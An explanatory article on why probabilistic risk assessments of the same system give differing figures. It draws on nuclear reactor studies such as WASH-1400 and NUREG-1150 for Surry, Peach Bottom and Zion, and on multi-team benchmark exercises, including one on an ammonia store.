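# Why repeated probabilistic risk assessments of the same system disagree when events occur between them

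## What a probabilistic risk assessment estimates and why a second one can differ

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex system will suffer specified accidents. Analysts list the ways the system could fail, estimate how often each would happen, and add up the results. Engineers developed the method largely for nuclear power plants, where it is also called probabilistic safety assessment, and other industries have since adopted it. The accidents of concern vary. Boyer (2018), in a NASA overview of the method, lists the loss of a crew, a leak of hydrocarbons and damage to a reactor core.

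Owners and regulators often assess the same system more than once, and the second risk estimate can be many times higher or lower than the first. An accident, a near miss or a redesign may have occurred between the two assessments, and any of these counts here as an intervening event. If the estimated risk doubles, the system may have become more dangerous, the analysts may have learned something, or they may have counted differently. To tell which of these explains the change, a reader needs to know how the analysts calculated each estimate, not just the totals.

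### From initiating events to a total

According to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Farmer proposed the general framework in 1967 and the NRC first applied it in full in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Farmer suggested considering a wide spectrum of accidents and attaching a likelihood to each, which removed the need to sort accidents into "credible" and "incredible" ones.

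A PRA begins with an initiating event, a disturbance that could lead to an accident, such as a pipe break or a loss of power. Analysts then draw an event tree. At each branch a safety system works or fails, and every path ends in a safe state or in some grade of accident. An accident sequence is an initiating event together with the failures that turn it into an accident.

Analysts estimate how likely each safety system is to fail by drawing a second diagram, the fault tree. They start with the failure of the system and work back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it, stopping at parts for which failure data exist. If two pumps must both fail, and their failures are independent, the analysts multiply the probabilities. If either of two unlikely faults would be enough, adding the probabilities gives a good approximation. EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA* for the UK EPR, a reactor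 design, uses fault trees and expresses its result as core damage frequency, the expected number of severe core accidents per reactor per year.

A very small system shows the arithmetic. It has one initiating event, which happens 0.1 times a year on average, and one safety barrier, which fails 1 time in 100 when it has to act. An accident needs both:

0.1 per year × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents per year.

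A real plant has many initiating events and many barriers, so a model of it can contain thousands or millions of accident sequences. For each sequence, analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities of the failures that follow it. They then add the results to get the plant's accident rate.

A rate of 0.001 a year corresponds to an average wait of 1,000 years, which is easy to misread as a schedule. Under the standard model, the Poisson process, the chance of an accident is the same every year however long the system has already run. If λ is the rate, the probability of exactly R accidents in T years is

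P(R) = (λT)^R × e^(−λT) / R!

The small system has a 3 percent chance of at least one accident in thirty years of operation, while a hundred such systems together have a 95 percent chance over the same period. A cluster of events also doesn't prove that anything has changed. When Siu and colleagues simulated a process with an average gap of 100 years between events, the events came in clusters with an occasional long gap, and most gaps were shorter than average.

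### Chance, ignorance and the uncertainty interval

The formula describes chance variation, which specialists call aleatory uncertainty. Even an analyst who knew the rate exactly could not predict when the accident would happen. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the rate itself. Siu and colleagues use a pump to illustrate the difference. Nobody can know beforehand how many times the pump will fail in a series of trials, because that depends on chance. Its underlying failure rate is a fixed number, but nobody knows it precisely. More trials will reduce the uncertainty about the rate without making the next result any less random. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is a modelling decision, as Siu and colleagues acknowledge, and analysts have to declare where they drew it.

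Analysts express their uncertainty about a rate as a probability distribution over its possible values. The uncertainty interval usually runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so the analysts think there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate lies inside it. They consider the true rate equally likely to be above or below the median. The mean is the average of the possible rates weighted by their probabilities, so a small chance of a very high rate can pull it far above the median.

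Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant whose core damage frequency has a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with an interval from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per year. The median is 1 in 100,000, and the mean is 2.7 times higher, at the 76th percentile. Two teams with identical beliefs could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of 2.7 if one reported the median and the other the mean.

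Published intervals also tend to be too narrow. They typically include uncertainty about the model's inputs but not about the model itself, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2021 report *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* points out. In most of the broad reactor studies of the 1980s that Siu and colleagues collected, the 95th percentile was already about ten or more times the 5th, without any allowance for model error or omitted hazards.

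Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, go further and argue that PRA totals are systematically too low. A PRA adds up known causes of accidents, and for a new system these may be a small part of all the causes there are. The rest is underappreciated risk: risk that is unknown, or known but rated far too low, when the analysts do their work. If the known and unknown causes are independent, their probabilities combine as

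P(total) = P(known) + P(unknown) − P(known) × P(unknown).

Suppose the model puts the chance of failure at 0.1, while experience with similar systems suggests 0.3. The unknown causes must then contribute about 0.22, more than twice the model's figure. This calculation requires someone to supply the 0.3. Everett and Dezfuli argue that engineers usually have such a figure in mind, since most systems have predecessors, and they cite launch vehicles, whose failure rates have fallen no lower than around 1 in 200 launches. That seems right for rockets, but for a system with no close relatives the overall figure would be little more than a guess, and two teams could easily guess differently.

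### Why the second figure moves

The most obvious reason is that the system changed. Operators add a generator, rewrite a procedure or replace a valve, and the actual risk falls, or rises if the change was a bad one. Other reasons usually contribute too. Plant studies from the mid-1990s implied about 0.01 core damage accidents a year across a fleet of 100 US reactors. Later estimates, most of them from 2008 onwards, implied about half that for the fleet then operating, although the estimate rose at some plants. Siu and colleagues credit both plant improvements and better modelling for the drop, so not all of it is a gain in safety.

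The evidence can also change while the system stays the same. Early PRAs took many initiating event frequencies from expert judgement, and operating records later showed that the experts had set them too high. New evidence can change a model's structure as well as its numbers. The Reactor Safety Study gave the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant only cursory treatment. As analysts learned more from the fire, they built detailed fire models and used them in their studies of the Zion and Indian Point plants. New evidence can also come without an accident. After a French study found that the risk of core damage during shutdown could, under some conditions, rival the risk at full power, the NRC commissioned shutdown studies of two American plants.

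A hazard can change even when nobody has modified the system. An earthquake, for example, may release the strain on one fault and add stress to a neighbouring one. The standard PRA model cannot represent this, because it assumes that the physical process behind the events stays constant and that past events do not affect future ones; the IAEA describes the processes in it as "memoryless". For a fault that slipped yesterday, such a model gives the same probability of an earthquake today as it did last week. Analysts who believe that the fault needs time to reload have to use another model, and their estimate will depend on the date of the assessment.

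Assessments can also differ in scope, meaning the hazards, operating phases and outcomes they include. Suppose the small system also has a rarer initiating event, which happens 0.01 times a year and against which the barrier fails 1 time in 20. This event adds 0.0005 accidents a year. A team that includes it reports 0.0015 accidents a year, while a team that leaves it out reports 0.001, even though the two teams agree on all the facts.

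The definition of the bad outcome also affects the estimate. Core damage can begin well before core melt. At Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, about 40 minutes passed between the first damage to the fuel and the first melting. An accident that operators stop in such an interval counts as core damage but not as core melt. Some PRAs have treated the difference as negligible, on the ground that operators have little realistic chance of stopping a severe accident in so short a time. A later review of plant studies mostly accepted this, but noted that it can matter which systems the analysts assume will still work once the core is uncovered.

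Assessments that differ in scope can also produce the same estimate. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the accident rate for 100 reactors at about 0.005 a year. Siu and colleagues arrived at the same figure four decades later and call the match largely coincidental. Their total included hazards such as earthquakes and fires and floods inside the plant, for which the 1975 total had no quantified contribution.

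Finally, the method or the team may change. Analysts commonly start with deliberately pessimistic assumptions and refine only the accident sequences that look important, so later refinement can lower the total risk estimate even when neither the plant nor the evidence has changed. The IAEA adds that realism varies within a single assessment, with some hazards modelled in detail and others given a cautious upper bound. The total therefore depends partly on which hazards, such as fires or floods, a team spends its time on.

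### One accident, three effects

These reasons are hard to separate after an accident because a single accident can trigger several of them. It is evidence, usually that the risk was higher than the analysts had thought. It also prompts repairs, which lower the risk from then on, and in some systems it physically alters the hazard. Siu and colleagues make the related point that analysts would have to re-evaluate the constant-rate model or apply it afresh after a major accident, since the accident could cause changes that break the model's assumptions.

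Suppose the small system has its accident. The investigators conclude that the barrier had been failing 1 time in 25 all along. The owners then repair it and remove three quarters of those failures. The accident has also used up part of whatever drives the initiating event, which from now on happens half as often. (The figures are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

| Stage | Initiating events per year | Barrier fails | Accidents per year |
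| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First assessment | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 0.001 |
| Old system, with what the accident taught | 0.1 | 1 in 25 | 0.004 |
| After the repair | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 0.001 |
| After the change in the hazard | 0.05 | 1 in 100 | 0.0005 |

The risk fell by seven eighths, from a level four times as high as anyone had supposed, but the first and last rows alone suggest that it only halved. If the hazard had not changed, the two published figures would have been identical, and the risk would have appeared unchanged. The second row shows the higher starting level. To fill it in, analysts need a retrospective recalculation, in which they run the later risk model on the earlier version of the system.

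An event between two assessments can make them differ without being an accident. A precursor is a real event that completes part of an accident sequence and then stops, such as an initiating event that the barrier only just contains. The NRC evaluates and ranks precursors every year under a programme that Congress mandated. A precursor supplies evidence and may lead to repairs, but often leaves the hazard unchanged.

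### Assessments that do not overlap

People say that two assessments "do not overlap" and may mean any of three things by it.

People who say two assessments disagree may mean that their uncertainty intervals do not overlap. For example, one team might estimate 0.0003 to 0.003 accidents a year and another 0.004 to 0.04. If both teams were describing the same system at the same date, at least one interval must miss the true rate. A miss does not prove that the assessment was poor, because even a sound 90 percent interval misses one time in ten, and real intervals, which leave out model error, probably miss more often. If the system changed between the two dates, both intervals may be correct.

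Two assessments may use data from separate periods. For example, one might use operating records up to 1985 and the other records from 1986 onwards, so that no pump failure or power cut appears in both. The resulting intervals could still be almost identical. If the system stayed much the same, that agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two teams that used the same records.

Two probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) can also differ in scope. For example, one may cover equipment failures at full power and the other earthquakes. Their figures then estimate different risks, and a reader who wants the total can add them if both PRAs define an accident the same way. If the scopes partly overlap, the reader has to find the shared part before comparing the figures. Siu and colleagues therefore tell readers to check that the estimates they compare come from PRAs with the same scope.

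Two figures that differ in any of these ways can both have been reasonable when analysts produced them. A PRA reflects one design and the knowledge available at one date. It does not forecast what will happen next. Siu and colleagues compare it to the odds on a pair of fair dice. Seven is the most likely total, at 1 in 6, but rolling a twelve would not show that the odds were wrong. Similarly, an accident that analysts rated as improbable does not by itself refute their estimate. Siu and colleagues consider it a better check to compare the causes in the model with the causes of the accident.

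That check can show that the analysts made a mistake. Leaving out a cause is defensible if it hardly mattered to the decision at hand or if nobody knew of it yet. But if they left out something that was already in the plant's own records, their estimate was wrong when they published it.

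## Assessments of the same plant made at the same time

If assessments of a system made before and after an accident differ by a factor of five, they might have differed as much without the accident. Some evidence comes from unchanged installations that were assessed twice at the same date or by several teams at once. The estimates often differed by much more than a factor of five.

### One reactor, two sets of earthquake curves

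*Analysis of Core Damage Frequency* (Bohn, Lambright and colleagues, 1990), a report for the NRC, estimated how often earthquakes would damage the core of Surry Unit 1, a reactor in south-eastern Virginia. The mean was 0.000116 a year, or about 1 in 8,600, with earthquake hazard curves from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. It was 0.000025 a year, or 1 in 40,000, with curves from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body. The same team produced both estimates, so the factor of 4.6 between them comes entirely from the hazard curves.

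A hazard curve gives the expected number of times a year that shaking at a site will exceed any given strength. To calculate a core damage frequency from the curve, analysts divide the range of shaking into bands, multiply the frequency of each band by the chance that such shaking would lead to core damage, and add the results.

Most of the risk can come from the rarest shaking. Suppose two groups of experts agree that peak acceleration at a site will exceed 0.2 g (a fifth of the acceleration of gravity) once in 1,000 years. One group expects it to exceed 0.4 g once in 10,000 years and the other once in 2,000 years. If the chance of core damage is 1 percent between 0.2 and 0.4 g and 20 percent above that, the two groups' curves give

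0.0009 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.000029 a year

0.0005 × 0.01 + 0.0005 × 0.2 = 0.000105 a year.

The groups agree about moderate earthquakes, and the second estimate is still nearly four times the first. (These figures are invented.)

Experts can disagree this much about the eastern United States because strong earthquakes there are rare and instruments have recorded few of them. Experts therefore have to judge where future earthquakes could start, how often large ones occur and how quickly the shaking fades with distance. Livermore and EPRI also collected these judgements differently, with Livermore questioning experts individually and EPRI organising its earth scientists into teams. One Livermore expert's model predicted unusually strong shaking and had a large effect on the laboratory's averages. After Livermore questioned its experts again in the early 1990s, its revised curves were closer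 to EPRI's.

Whether the gap matters depends on the decision. *Evaluation of Potential Severe Accidents During Low Power and Shutdown Operations* (Budmitz, Davis and colleagues, 1994) used both sets of curves to study Surry during refuelling, in two periods when operators have partly drained the coolant. The mean was below 1 in a million a year with either set, partly because the plant spends only 6.6 percent of its time in those conditions. A regulator asking whether earthquakes during these periods were a serious threat would have got the same answer from both.

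### The Ispra exercises

At Surry, one team changed one input. Much more can vary when several teams each build their own model. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, organised a series of exercises to find out how much. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists four exercises, on system reliability, common cause failures, human error and whole accident sequences.

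In a common cause failure, a single fault disables several components that are supposed to back each other up. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes how ten teams analyzed such failures in the auxiliary feedwater system of Grohnde, a West German reactor, using the same set of questions. Teams can easily disagree because small differences in their assumptions have large effects on the result. Suppose two pumps each fail 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. If 1 percent of each pump's failures have a shared cause, the figure is about 2 in 10,000, and if 5 percent do, it is about 6 in 10,000. Records of such failures are usually too sparse to distinguish 1 percent from 5 percent.

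*Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) reports that the Joint Research Centre recruited fifteen teams from eleven countries for the exercise on human error. In the first stage each team chose which operator errors to analyse, and their choices differed, so the organisers could not compare the results directly. The organisers then defined the errors more explicitly, but the estimates still varied considerably. It took three rounds before all the teams were analysing the same tasks at the same level of detail.

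Two teams assessing the same plant at the same time could reach different results because of their methods or because of the people applying them. A later international study compared thirteen teams' predictions with the performance of real crews in a control-room simulator, but almost every method was used by only one team, so the two explanations were hard to separate. A US study then assigned each method to several teams and could separate them. It found that some of the variation came from parts of the methods that analysts could apply in more than one way.

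*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that in the first Ispra work on system reliability, each team's own error range was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. This adds to the evidence that published uncertainty intervals tend to be too narrow.

### Seven teams and an ammonia store

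Lauridsen and colleagues reported on ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from six countries assessed the same ammonia store, which supplied a fertiliser plant. The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a truck station.

The organisers gave every team the same documents, arranged one visit to the site and circulated the answers to all questions. Each team first searched for hazards by its own method. The lists differed substantially in detail, but all seven teams found the most important hazards. The teams then used their own models and data to calculate frequencies and consequences for the accidents they had identified and for eleven that all the teams analysed. Six teams estimated probabilities, while the seventh used a deterministic method and counted how many independent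 failures each accident would require.

The frequencies differed by up to four orders of magnitude. The organisers traced part of this to the teams' different assumptions about the site, so they specified some of the site details and asked the teams to estimate the frequencies again. For example, every pipe section was now 10 metres long, and eight ships and ten trucks unloaded each year. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for seven of the eleven accidents.

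| Accident | Teams' own inputs | Some inputs fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Major leak from the feed pipe | 42 | 26 |
| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Rupture of a truck tank | 150 | 3,100 |

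Two teams' estimates for the 10-inch pipe differed by a factor of 8,500, nearly all of it due to different assumptions about length, hours of use and failure rate. One team counted 100 metres of pipe, in use for 20 hours a year. The other counted 900 metres, in use all year, and assumed twice the failure rate per metre. The length accounts for a factor of 9, the hours for 438 and the failure rate for 2, which multiply to about 7,900. The highest estimate came from a team that counted only 10 metres but added damage from external impacts, which dominated its result.

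Most of this disagreement was about facts an operator could have supplied, such as how long the pipe was and how often it carried ammonia, rather than about how pipes fail. Lauridsen and colleagues accept that the plant's staff took little part and that the wording of the common accidents was ambiguous. The spread in the first column is therefore probably wider than it would be among teams with full access to a plant.

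With the shared inputs, the median spread across all eleven accidents falls from about 150-fold to 44-fold. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck unloading arm. This understates the spread, since their figures also show a 620-fold spread for the ship arm and a 3,100-fold spread for the truck tank. The truck tank's spread widened because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold between the rounds.

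The truck arm remained an outlier because one team split the accident into four causes: mechanical rupture, accidental movement of the truck, a defective flange and a badly connected one. Generic failure data existed only for mechanical rupture. The team guessed the frequencies of the other three, and these guesses made up most of its total. The other five teams' estimates differ by a factor of 40. Lauridsen and colleagues call this team's estimate exceptionally pessimistic, but it isn't obviously the worst of the six. A truck can move during unloading even if there are no data on how often this happens, and a team that leaves out causes for lack of data will tend to report a lower figure.

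The teams' estimates of the consequences also varied, often because they defined terms differently. For the refrigerated tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that all the ammonia escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner tank failed while the outer concrete wall held, and one assumed that 40 percent of the roof broke. Estimates of the share of ammonia that would evaporate if a ship's tank ruptured over water ranged from 8 to 60 percent, because experts did not yet understand the process well.

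When the teams combined frequencies and consequences, the disagreement looked smaller on a map. Five teams produced contours that could be compared, each marking the area around the plant where a permanent resident would face at least a given yearly chance of being killed by an accident there. For a chance of 1 in 100,000, the average radius ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. For 1 in a million, it ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, a factor of two. Similar distances can hide a large difference in frequency, because where risk falls steeply with distance, a team that estimates ten times the risk draws its contour only a little further out. The estimated death tolls still differed widely. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, they ranged from 20 to 2,000 people for a single accident, using a fictitious population.

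### Do rankings agree better than totals?

Analysts can reply that a PRA is mainly for finding the largest risks, so disagreement about totals is acceptable if teams rank the accidents in the same order. Lauridsen and colleagues report that the six probabilistic teams largely agreed on the ranking, and all agreed that a truck tank rupture was the least likely accident.

Their figures support a weaker claim. In the first round, one of the six teams rated the 10-inch pipe rupture less likely than the truck tank rupture, and only four rated the ship unloading arm accident most likely. In the second round, all six rated the ship unloading arm accident most likely, but only four rated the truck tank rupture least likely.

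Kendall's W measures how closely whole rankings agree. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. For the eight accidents that all six teams quantified, W is 0.68 in the first round and 0.59 in the second. The drop is largely due to the team that changed its mind about the truck tank; without that team, W is 0.77 and then 0.76. The teams agreed on the order to a fair degree, but sharing inputs did not make them agree more on it, even though it narrowed most of the spreads.

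The seventh team ranked the accidents by counting barriers and got a very different order, with both truck accidents among the most likely and the ship arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute the reversal to the method, which did not account for how strong each barrier was. Agreement on the order may therefore depend on using similar methods.

The Surry study partly supports the reply. Bohn and colleagues put the core damage frequency from fires at 0.0000113 a year, so earthquakes ranked first with either set of curves. The earthquake figure was ten times the fire figure with Livermore's curves and about twice with EPRI's. An owner deciding which hazard to study first could therefore use either set. But a planner deciding whether to allow houses a kilometre from an ammonia store needs an absolute figure, as does anyone asking whether the risk rose after an accident.

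### Japanese and American reactors

Differences in national practice can also change the totals. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven Japanese pressurised water reactors with 26 American ones of the same generation. The mean core damage frequency from internal faults at full power was 0.0000025 a year for the Japanese reactors and 0.000024 for the American ones. The means differ by a factor of about nine and the medians by about six. Two of the Japanese reactors had lower figures than one of the newer American designs in the comparison.

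The gap is between different plants, so it does not directly measure variation between teams, and it is evidence about modelling practice only to the extent that differences between the plants can't explain it. Before comparing the figures, Narukawa and colleagues subtracted internal flooding from the American ones wherever they could identify it, because the Japanese assessments generally treat flooding separately. Most of the American assessments were also older, but the researchers found no clear tendency for later assessments to give lower figures. They conclude that neither flooding nor timing alone can account for the gap.

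Some of the difference probably reflects a real change in risk. After the Fukushima accident, Japanese operators installed additional equipment for severe accidents, including a separate safety facility. An earlier assessment estimated that this facility alone roughly halved core damage frequency, and that other equipment added under the new rules had a similar effect.

Japanese analysts also tend to use lower failure rates than American analysts for several important components, including emergency diesel generators and pumps, in some cases by a factor of ten. Loss of electrical power accounts for much of the estimated risk at many American plants, but several of them would still have relatively high totals without that contribution. Narukawa and colleagues argue that the low Japanese figures reflect data and modelling choices and are not direct measures of safety. That seems right, but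 the lower failure rates could also mean that Japanese pumps fail less often. Narukawa and colleagues did not recalculate the totals with different failure data, so they can't say how much of the gap would remain.

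## The Surry and Peach Bottom reactors, assessed in 1975 and 1990

The NRC has published two assessments of the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia and the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, about 15 years apart. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the first, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. The second, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150, also covers three other plants.

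Before 1975, engineers expected a severe accident no more than about once in a million years of reactor operation. In 1975, Rasmussen's team estimated a frequency tens of times higher but expected much less harm to the public. By 1990, the estimated frequency had fallen at both plants. In the meantime, the owners had modified the plants, the Three Mile Island accident had happened, and analysts had improved their methods.

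### The estimates side by side

The table shows core damage accidents per million reactor-years, so a median of 23 means 0.000023 per reactor-year. It covers internal events, such as pipe breaks and power failures, but not fires or earthquakes. Most of the figures come from a committee of outside experts that Herbert Kouts chaired. Taylor (1990) sent the committee's report to the NRC's commissioners in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*.

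| Plant and study | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surry, 1975 | about 10 | 60 | 350 |
| Surry, 1990 | 6.8 | 23 | 130 |
| Peach Bottom, 1975 | about 6 | 29 | 130 |
| Peach Bottom, 1990 | about 0.3 | 1.9 | 13 |

The Kouts committee gave the upper end of each interval as a multiple of the median. The lower ends marked "about" are rough estimates, found by dividing the median by the same multiple, which assumes a lognormal distribution. For Surry in 1990, this method would give a lower end of 4, while the NRC published 6.8.

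In its chapter on Surry, the NRC gives the 1975 result as 46 per million, which is a point estimate, rather than 60, which is the median of a distribution. The fall at Surry is therefore twofold if measured from 46 and 2.6-fold if measured from 60.

In another chapter, *Perspectives on Frequency of Core Damage*, the NRC compares the two studies and finds "considerable overlap" between their intervals at both plants. That description is fair for Surry, where each study's median lies inside the other's interval, but it overstates the overlap at Peach Bottom, where the 1975 median of 29 is more than twice the top of the 1990 interval. The NRC does say that the change is more significant at Peach Bottom than at Surry.

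The NRC also advises readers to compare whole distributions and to calculate the probability that one risk is lower than another. A rough version needs only the figures above. If both distributions are lognormal, and k is the 95th percentile divided by the median, the standard deviation of the logarithm is

s = ln(k) / 1.645.

If the errors in the two studies are also unrelated, the gap between the medians, in standard deviations, is

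z = ln(median in 1975 / median in 1990) / √(s₁² + s₂²).

For Surry, z is 0.64, which gives a 74 percent probability that the risk was lower in 1990. For Peach Bottom, z is 1.84 and the probability is 97 percent. These probabilities assume the 1975 distributions were accurate, but by 1990 analysts knew that the 1975 study had missed things.

The NRC gives two main reasons for the lower figures. PRAs are "snapshots in time", and both owners had changed equipment and procedures between the two assessments. Analysts had also refined their methods, which could raise or lower an estimate. Better models let them drop some overcautious assumptions, but they had also learned from experience about kinds of failure that the 1975 team had barely recognised.

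### Surry: more leaks, lower risk

In the 1975 study, most of the risk at Surry came from accidents in which the reactor loses cooling water through a broken pipe or similar leak. These accidents and leaks that bypass the containment building made up 72 percent of the core damage frequency.

Analysts later recognised that leaks could also come from the seals on the pumps that circulate water through the reactor. These seals need constant cooling and can fail if it stops. Including seal failures raised the estimated rate of small leaks tenfold.

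Yet the estimated risk from small leaks fell substantially, so the chance that the safety systems fail to cope with a leak must have fallen more than tenfold. According to the NRC, one reason was that Surry's owner had cross-connected the two reactors' high-pressure injection systems, auxiliary feedwater systems and refuelling water tanks since the 1975 study. If one reactor's system failed, operators could now use the other's.

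The NRC estimated that Surry's cross-connections cut the core damage frequency from internal events by about a factor of three. Without them, the 1990 median would have been about 3 × 23 = 69 per million, close to the 60 of 1975. By this rough estimate, the cross-connections explain the whole fall, and the other differences between the two assessments, including the seal failures and better failure data, roughly cancelled each other out.

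The calculation is limited because the NRC doesn't specify whether its factor applies to the median or the mean, and because the plant of 1975 differed in other ways. The value of one safety feature also depends on the others. If the steam generators can't cool the reactor, operators can inject water and release it through relief valves, a procedure called feed and bleed. The NRC credits it with reducing core damage frequency by a factor of 1.4, but adds that the reduction would be much larger without the cross-connected feedwater. A reconciliation that removes one feature at a time can therefore give different answers depending on the order of removal.

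By 1990 the main threat at Surry was station blackout, in which a plant loses both grid power and its emergency generators. Blackouts and other disturbances that don't begin with a leak made up 77 percent of the mean core damage frequency, up from 28 percent in 1975.

Blackouts' share of the estimated risk could have risen without blackouts becoming more likely. The 1990 mean was 40 per million, with 9 from leaks and containment bypass and 31 from everything else. If the 1975 distribution was lognormal, its mean was about 105, and applying the 1975 percentages gives about 75 from leaks and bypass and 30 from everything else. On that assumption, the estimated risk from leaks and bypass fell by nearly 90 percent, while the rest hardly changed.

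The cross-connections helped less in blackouts. Analysts judged that if Unit 1 lost all power, a single injection pump at Unit 2 could not both cool Unit 1 by feed and bleed and supply Unit 2's reactor. Some of the shift also comes from classification. When a blackout made the pump seals overheat and leak, the analysts counted the accident as a blackout. Grouping accidents by how the core loses its water would show a smaller change.

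The estimate for long blackouts, which contributed 22 of the 40 accidents per million, also depends on a disputed assumption. Analysts expected the batteries to run the instruments for four hours and allowed another three hours for operators to restore power before the core was uncovered. The Kouts committee objected that the analysts had not explained how the plant would survive those three hours without instruments or control.

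### Peach Bottom: changes that pulled the same way

The median at Peach Bottom fell fifteenfold. Two kinds of accident made up 96 percent of the 1975 figure. In one, an anticipated transient without scram, the reactor fails to shut down after a fairly ordinary disturbance. In the other, the reactor shuts down but its systems cannot remove the heat the fuel still produces. Without these two kinds, the 1975 median would be about 1 per million, below the 1990 total.

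For each kind of accident, the NRC describes both a change at the plant and a change in the analysis. For accidents in which heat builds up in the containment, operators could now vent the containment to remove heat, and analysts allowed for some chance that core cooling would continue after the containment failed. For accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down, the owner had made improvements, and newer simulations showed less power in the core than older ones had. Lower power gave operators more opportunity to control the accident, for example with low-pressure injection pumps.

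Station blackout was also the largest contributor at Peach Bottom in 1990, although it was less likely there than at Surry. Peach Bottom's two units share four diesel generators, and a maintenance programme had cut the generators' failure rates by a factor of ten. *Summary of core damage frequency from internal initiators* (1986), a conference paper on the plant, also lists the generators' recent good performance among the reasons for its estimate. A later team would need to check whether that performance had lasted, since maintenance can get worse even when the equipment stays the same.

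The NRC concludes that changes to equipment and procedures appear to have reduced the risk at both plants, even after allowing for better data and newly recognised accidents. The evidence is stronger for Surry, where the total estimate fell even though the main new finding, the seal failures, added to it. At Peach Bottom, better modelling also lowered the estimate, and the NRC's comparison does not separate this effect from that of the plant changes. Some of the fifteenfold drop is probably a real gain in safety, but working out how much would require running the 1990 model on the 1975 plant.

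The 1990 figure is also low enough that an omitted hazard could change it substantially. The NRC advises caution about any core damage frequency below 10 per million reactor-years, because the analysts did not consider every kind of event. If both studies omitted a hazard that causes 10 accidents per million reactor-years, adding it would raise the medians to 39 and 11.9, and the fifteenfold fall would shrink to a little over threefold.

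### Three Mile Island and later rules

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island helped bring about the second study. Within a year, several people noticed that the damaged reactor had released far less radioactive material than they would have expected from the 1975 study. The NRC began to reassess how much material would escape in a severe accident. According to the Kouts committee, this work led to the decision to reassess the whole risk at several plants.

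The accident also greatly accelerated research into what happens after the core is damaged. Rasmussen's team had assumed that every core damage accident would also defeat the containment. In the 1990 study, Surry's containment stays intact in about 80 percent of them. Using new data and methods, analysts raised their estimate of the pressure at which it would fail from 80 to 130 pounds per square inch. The median frequency of releasing at least a tenth of the core's iodine fell more than tenfold at Surry, while the core damage frequency fell only 2.6-fold.

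Estimates of releases could also change quickly without another accident. In the 1987 first draft of NUREG-1150, the greatest risk to the public from plants of Surry's type came from accidents that broke the containment early. In the 1989 second draft, the risk came mainly from accidents that bypassed the containment. The Kouts committee attributes the change partly to lower calculated pressures and higher estimates of the containments' strength.

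The changes that lowered core damage frequency are harder to trace to Three Mile Island. The NRC attributes Surry's cross-connections to a fire protection rule, the danger of breaks in high-energy pipes, and operating convenience, and does not list the accident as a reason. In comparing the two studies, the NRC does not attribute the venting or shutdown improvements at Peach Bottom to any particular rule or event. *Evolution of PRA methodology and insights since WASH-1400* (1986), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, which directed the new plant studies, refers more generally to plant changes under evolving regulations.

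The NRC's later rule on station blackout had no effect on the Surry estimate, although station blackout was the largest contributor to that estimate. The analysts modelled the plant as it stood in March 1988, before the changes that the rule required. The final report, published in December 1990, therefore described Surry as it had been nearly three years earlier.

*Analysis of core damage frequency from internal events* (1986) gave a first estimate for Surry and stated that the results depended to some degree on modelling assumptions and the choice of data. Bertucio and Julius (1990) redid the analysis to answer reviewers and because the plant's systems and procedures had changed significantly in the meantime.

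### Zion: an assessment that led to repairs

An assessment can itself cause a plant to change. Sattison and Hall (1990) analysed Zion, a plant in Illinois, for NUREG-1150 and estimated a mean core damage frequency of 340 per million reactor-years, with an interval from 110 to 840. Leaks through the pump seals accounted for about 85 percent of the mean. At Zion, a loss of cooling water could lead to a seal leak and core damage, whereas Surry has two independent ways to cool its seals.

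The owner, Commonwealth Edison, committed to making the cooling water more reliable, installing better seals and improving its procedures. The NRC's contractor told the Kouts committee that these changes could reduce the mean to about 50 per million, comparable with similar plants in the study. The committee recommended that the final report state this effect, because it considered the most important use of a PRA to be finding weaknesses that owners can fix. The NRC kept the original estimate in the final report and plotted the recalculated mean beside it.

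This comparison isolates the effect of plant changes better than the ones at Surry and Peach Bottom, because the contractor used the same method for both versions of the plant. The whole sevenfold fall therefore comes from the modifications. The new mean is less than half the lower bound of the old interval, but the two estimates don't conflict because they describe different versions of the plant.

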